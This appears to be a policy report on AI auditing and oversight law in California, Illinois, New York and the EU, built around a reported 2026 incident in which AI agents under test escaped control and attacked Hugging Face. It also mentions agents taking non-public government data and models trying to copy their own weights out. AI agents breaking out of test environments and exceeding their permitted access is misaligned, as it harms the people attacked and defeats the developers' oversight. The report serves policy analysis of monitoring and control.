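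### Illinois and New York

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which makes annual independent audits mandatory from 2028 for the companies it covers. The audits are due to start a year before California's register opens, so auditors in Illinois may have to develop methods that California later adopts.

A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's governance than its models, because a model can be released and withdrawn between two audits. Illinois will learn more if auditors can examine records from the whole year, not only the models in use when they visit.

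New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the act would require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The act would also create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties would reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Her office didn't mention a duty to hire outside auditors.

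The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, and faster reports could help investigators secure evidence before anyone deletes or alters it. But a company may know very little after 72 hours. The outside investigators needed weeks to establish how many agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has also used older laws to challenge an AI company's statements about safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The subpoena also covered other security incidents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to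 court over rogue AI behaviour* called the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The page doesn't cite SB 53, though breaking another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

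These older laws suit the case better than SB 53 in some ways. SB 53's false-statement rule covers only catastrophic risk, which involves dozens of serious casualties or a billion dollars in damage, but a company can mislead its customers about much smaller dangers. SB 53's penalty clause also provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to test its models safely.

OpenAI's safety statements are central to the complaint. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure environments that the models couldn't break out of. He alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping and hadn't followed its own internal policies.

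Some of the allegations match OpenAI's August report, in which the company admitted that it missed or didn't act on several warnings in the weeks before the attack. But missing a warning isn't the same as knowingly misleading customers, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public*, 2026). An audit that had warned OpenAI about that environment would have been strong evidence for this claim. The risk of creating such evidence gives companies a reason to fix the problems their auditors find, but it may also make some prefer not to receive warnings in writing.

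Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Another incident in the complaint occurred in June, when agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

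The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. A subpoena is much stronger than an evaluator's request, but the dispute suggests that even a state may need a court's help to get complete records.

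OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and hadn't identified another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

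OpenAI has a point about the other companies, since Anthropic's models and one of Meta's also broke into real systems during tests. But that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about how it ran its own tests. The independent report doesn't answer it either, because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

The fines could be small, depending on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two parts of OpenAI it has sued. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Counting misleading statements or misled customers instead might produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

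The lawsuit may be most valuable to outsiders for the information it produces. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". State lawyers could demand internal messages and question managers under oath, which no evaluator at OpenAI can do. But a judge may keep some evidence secret, and Myrow notes that the public is likely to learn much less if the parties settle before trial.

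Other authorities may also find out more. According to Myrow, 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation that could take years.

### What the White House Accord promises

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the document was described as a "statement of principles" and that the companies would voluntarily keep to "robust internal controls". NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

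The companies' promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" doesn't specify who counts as independent, who chooses and pays the outsider, what records they may see, or whether they can publish an unfavourable finding. A company could claim to have kept the promise whether it gave six evaluators an employee's access for a year or paid a consulting firm to spend a week reading its policies and kept the report secret.

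OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors, which it linked to the Accord, contain far more detail, but OpenAI negotiated the terms itself. More than two weeks before the signing, Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators. It is therefore hard to tell whether the Accord has led to any checks that wouldn't have happened anyway.

State law could give these promises some force. If Larkfield copied its promise into the framework that SB 53 requires, it would have to keep the promise or publicly withdraw it. If Larkfield advertised an independent auditor that it had never hired, California could argue that the company had misled its customers, much as the state argues against OpenAI. Neither route would guarantee a good audit, because a court could do little to enforce a promise as vague as the one in the Accord.

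### Who would write the standards

An auditor needs standards to check a company against. One proposal is for the industry to set up its own body to write them. Its members would know the technology and could revise the standards quickly. They could also agree on practical details, such as how long an evaluation should last or which records a company must keep.

Companies could choose standards they already meet, or standards that leave them as much discretion as the Frontier Model Forum's guidance does. An industry body would be more convincing if outsiders could vote on its standards and a public authority could reject weak ones.

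SB 813 requires the state agency to consult academics, auditors, AI companies, consumer groups, labour organisations and others. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency makes the final decisions, though it may depend heavily on the companies' engineers for technical advice.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

Reuters reported in November that members of Congress were debating AI regulation, including a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits.

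The main argument for compulsory audits is that a company can refuse, limit or end a voluntary one. The companies with the weakest safeguards may be the least willing to accept an audit. The California working group pointed to the tobacco industry, where companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient". A legal duty would also prevent careful developers from bearing costs that their competitors avoid.

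The Los Angeles Times noted that OpenAI's leaders have compared making AI safe to making cars safer by improving roads and enforcing seat-belt and traffic laws. They were arguing for making powerful AI widely available, not for audits. But governments enforce traffic laws, so the comparison gives little support to a purely voluntary system.

The practical arguments against compulsory audits are serious. With so few specialists, a sudden legal duty could push companies to hire firms that can complete the paperwork but don't know how to test a model. Legislators might also write today's methods into law just before those methods become obsolete. More audits would also mean more copies of sensitive information.

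These arguments support starting with a narrow audit requirement. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether the model it released is the one it tested, and whether its filters run on all the traffic they are supposed to cover. It makes much less sense to require a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model poses a low risk of catastrophe, since experts with the same evidence can disagree about that. A narrow audit would still have to include the company's internal models, because those carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

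Companies may also object to meeting different requirements in each state. California has tried to limit duplication. SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar rules elsewhere, and SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reports. A single national standard would avoid differences between states but could be weaker than the state laws it replaced.

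CBS News reported that Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. Bonta has opposed several federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and in September 2026 he and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. If Congress passes a law that overrides state rules, it will override SB 53 wherever the two conflict, even if the federal law requires less.

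## The European Union's code of practice and inspection powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already demand access to a company's AI model and fine the company if it refuses. Its AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The act's strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

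Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

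The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into detailed steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that sign can show they comply with the act by following the code, while others must show it by other means.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in early September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list. The AI Act still applies to them, but they can argue that they meet its duties without following the code's rules on outside evaluators.

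### When a company must use outside evaluators

At a minimum, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the signatory to have independent external evaluators test the model as part of this assessment, with two exceptions.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. If Larkfield releases a smaller version of Lark-4 that scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and creates no new dangers, Larkfield can skip the outside evaluation. The older model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but a model released before the chapter was published can also serve as the comparison if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

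The second exception applies when a company searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. This could easily happen, because the field has only a few hundred specialists. The company may then release the model without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

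The company chooses its evaluators and must explain the choice to the AI Office. Evaluators need relevant expertise and adequate information security, and they must not depend on the company financially. The chapter doesn't prohibit the company from paying evaluators or specify how much income from one company would amount to dependence.

Evaluators must get adequate access, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, relevant training data and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. SecureBio had four for GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office would have good reason to ask about this, although it doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators.

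After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards. A company normally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This gives them a stronger right to publish than SecureBio has at Anthropic, which must approve SecureBio's report. But the required access doesn't extend to the internal records and staff that embedded evaluators see.

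The rules may also miss models that a company never releases. The chapter covers development and internal use, but companies can run the lighter development-stage tests themselves. Outside evaluators might therefore never test an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### What the code requires for weight security

Signatories must list the attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include outside criminals, defined in the chapter as a group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. The list must also include insiders, such as senior managers and researchers with access to sensitive resources, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company.

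Anthropic's ASL-3 claim excludes employees who can access the model weights. But Anthropic has signed the code's safety and security chapter, so the security goal it gives the AI Office should cover them. Anthropic admits that no frontier developer can currently withstand such insiders, and the public can't see how it reconciles that with the goal.

The specific measures against insiders are fairly modest. They include background checks, staff training and isolated environments for running models. Other measures protect unreleased weights more generally:

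- a register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- encryption in storage and in transit;
- limits on how fast data can leave through connected software;
- a check at least every six months of who and what has access.

A proper check every six months would have found the contractor's account that could read Lark-4's weights. Companies may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

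The chapter requires much less outside checking of security than of model behaviour. It calls for regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company makes the first judgement about that. It also calls for frequent simulated attacks and for bug bounties, as appropriate, but the company's own staff can carry out the attacks. Larkfield could therefore follow the chapter without letting an outsider examine its storage server.

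### The full report and the public summary

Before releasing a model, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The signatory may redact only what national security laws require. The AI Office can let a signatory that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. Signatories must generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

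The company publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken its protections. Unlike California's law, the chapter doesn't require the company to describe and justify each removal.

| Subject | Full report to the AI Office | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
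| Model tests | All results relevant to systemic risk, the methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | High-level description of the risk assessment's results |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, the reasons for choosing them, and the access and resources they had | No specific requirement |
| Weight security | The attackers considered, every protective measure, and any available outside reviews | High-level description of the measures |
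| Decision to release | Detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | No specific requirement |

If Larkfield's summary mentions "extensive external testing", a reader has to trust the company. The AI Office can see that the testing lasted four days, read the evaluator's report and request more samples to check the scoring. The evaluator can also send the details of its access directly to the AI Office. The AI Office can compare Larkfield's answers with those of its competitors, which an evaluator working with only one company cannot do.

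The AI Office also learns of more incidents than California does. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. California requires a report of such a theft only if somebody is hurt. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's incidents before the public found out.

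### The Commission's powers

Companies wrote or supplied nearly everything in these reports, so the Commission needs other ways to check them. It can start by formally requesting documents and any other information needed to show compliance. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

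For such an evaluation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows that access to include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything available to the company's own employees. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. OpenAI's embedded assessors have no comparable protection, since they work on equipment that OpenAI controls.

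This resembles the access that Brundage and colleagues want for AAL-3, the level at which auditors start looking for deception. But the regulation concerns access to a model and the systems around it, and doesn't mention searching offices or interviewing staff.

The Commission chooses the experts, though the company can object. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as earlier appointments by the Commission. The rule doesn't automatically exclude organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which have agreements with OpenAI, but a strict reading would leave the Commission with few experienced evaluators.

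*Article 93* allows the European Commission to order a company to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

Companies that intentionally or negligently break the rules face fines of up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the 3 per cent limit applies and the maximum fine exceeds €15 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

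### A security claim from request to fine

Larkfield writes in its Model Report that only 40 approved employees can access the weights of Lark-4. The AI Office asks for the register of storage locations and the latest access check. Larkfield sends both, and the access check lists 40 employees but omits the contractor's account.

The register lists three storage servers, but the access check covers only two. If the documents agreed, the AI Office might well stop there. Larkfield's explanation of the discrepancy is vague, so the AI Office consults the Board and starts an evaluation with two appointed experts. The Commission's decision specifies the access they need and the deadline. Larkfield might object that a storage server isn't part of the model or its hosting infrastructure, and a court might have to settle that. If Larkfield loses and still refuses access, the Commission can fine it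 for the refusal alone.

The experts gain access and find that the contractor's account can read the weights. Larkfield closes the account, which ends the immediate danger, but the Commission could still fine it for the earlier failure or the incomplete answer. The Commission opens proceedings and sends Larkfield its preliminary findings. Larkfield has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed.

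Larkfield may say it forgot the account. That could count against an accusation of intent, but the Commission can also fine it for negligence. With an annual turnover of €4 billion, Larkfield would face a fine of up to €120 million. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

Because the Commission must protect business secrets, the public might learn that Larkfield's claim was false without learning which server was exposed. The public would still learn more than it did from Larkfield's letter about its penetration test.

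### The requests of August 2026

Until August, the Commission had to negotiate for access to AI models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that Anthropic had made no similar offer for Mythos after four or five meetings with the Commission. In July, the Commission's plan for AI and cybersecurity still relied on negotiated access (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*).

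The Commission first used its new powers in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which dates the requests to 29 August, distinguishes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The figure of 30 therefore doesn't show how many companies had to answer questions about security.

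The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests hadn't gone to every developer because the Commission was already in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, cash.ch named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in the headline *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

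Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing the replies and that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. None of these reports mentions a compulsory evaluation or a fine. The requests still matter because the AI Office can compare the answers on outside evaluations and security with each company's Model Reports.

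### Objections and the Commission's answers

The AI Office may have too few people to use its powers well. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone, and expected the rules to apply to between 5 and 15 developers. If there were 15, a staff of 40 would provide fewer than three people per developer, while METR has six at Anthropic. The drafters also warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

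Virkkunen replied that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the work, and that companies would have to provide information and access from August. The Commission can also call on the 60 independent experts described in its *AI Scientific Panel*. They can issue warnings and advise on test methods, but they don't replace full-time staff. The drafters recommended copying Britain's AISI, which pays technical specialists unusually well for government and has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

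Companies also have reason to worry about their secrets, because an authority that holds unredacted reports from every major developer would be an obvious target for spies. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect its access to models, a spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. The July regulation partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to assess experts' security before appointing them and requiring the experts to keep what they learn confidential.

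*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued for industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight, partly because practices change quickly. Virkkunen answered similar doubts by saying that the act covers a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission draws on the scientific panel's advice. The drafters had wanted the chapter updated regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

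The Commission has also responded to the concern that it depends on what companies tell it. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. These should help it check claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. They won't show who can log in to the server that stores the model's weights, so the Commission will also need people who can examine a company's security.
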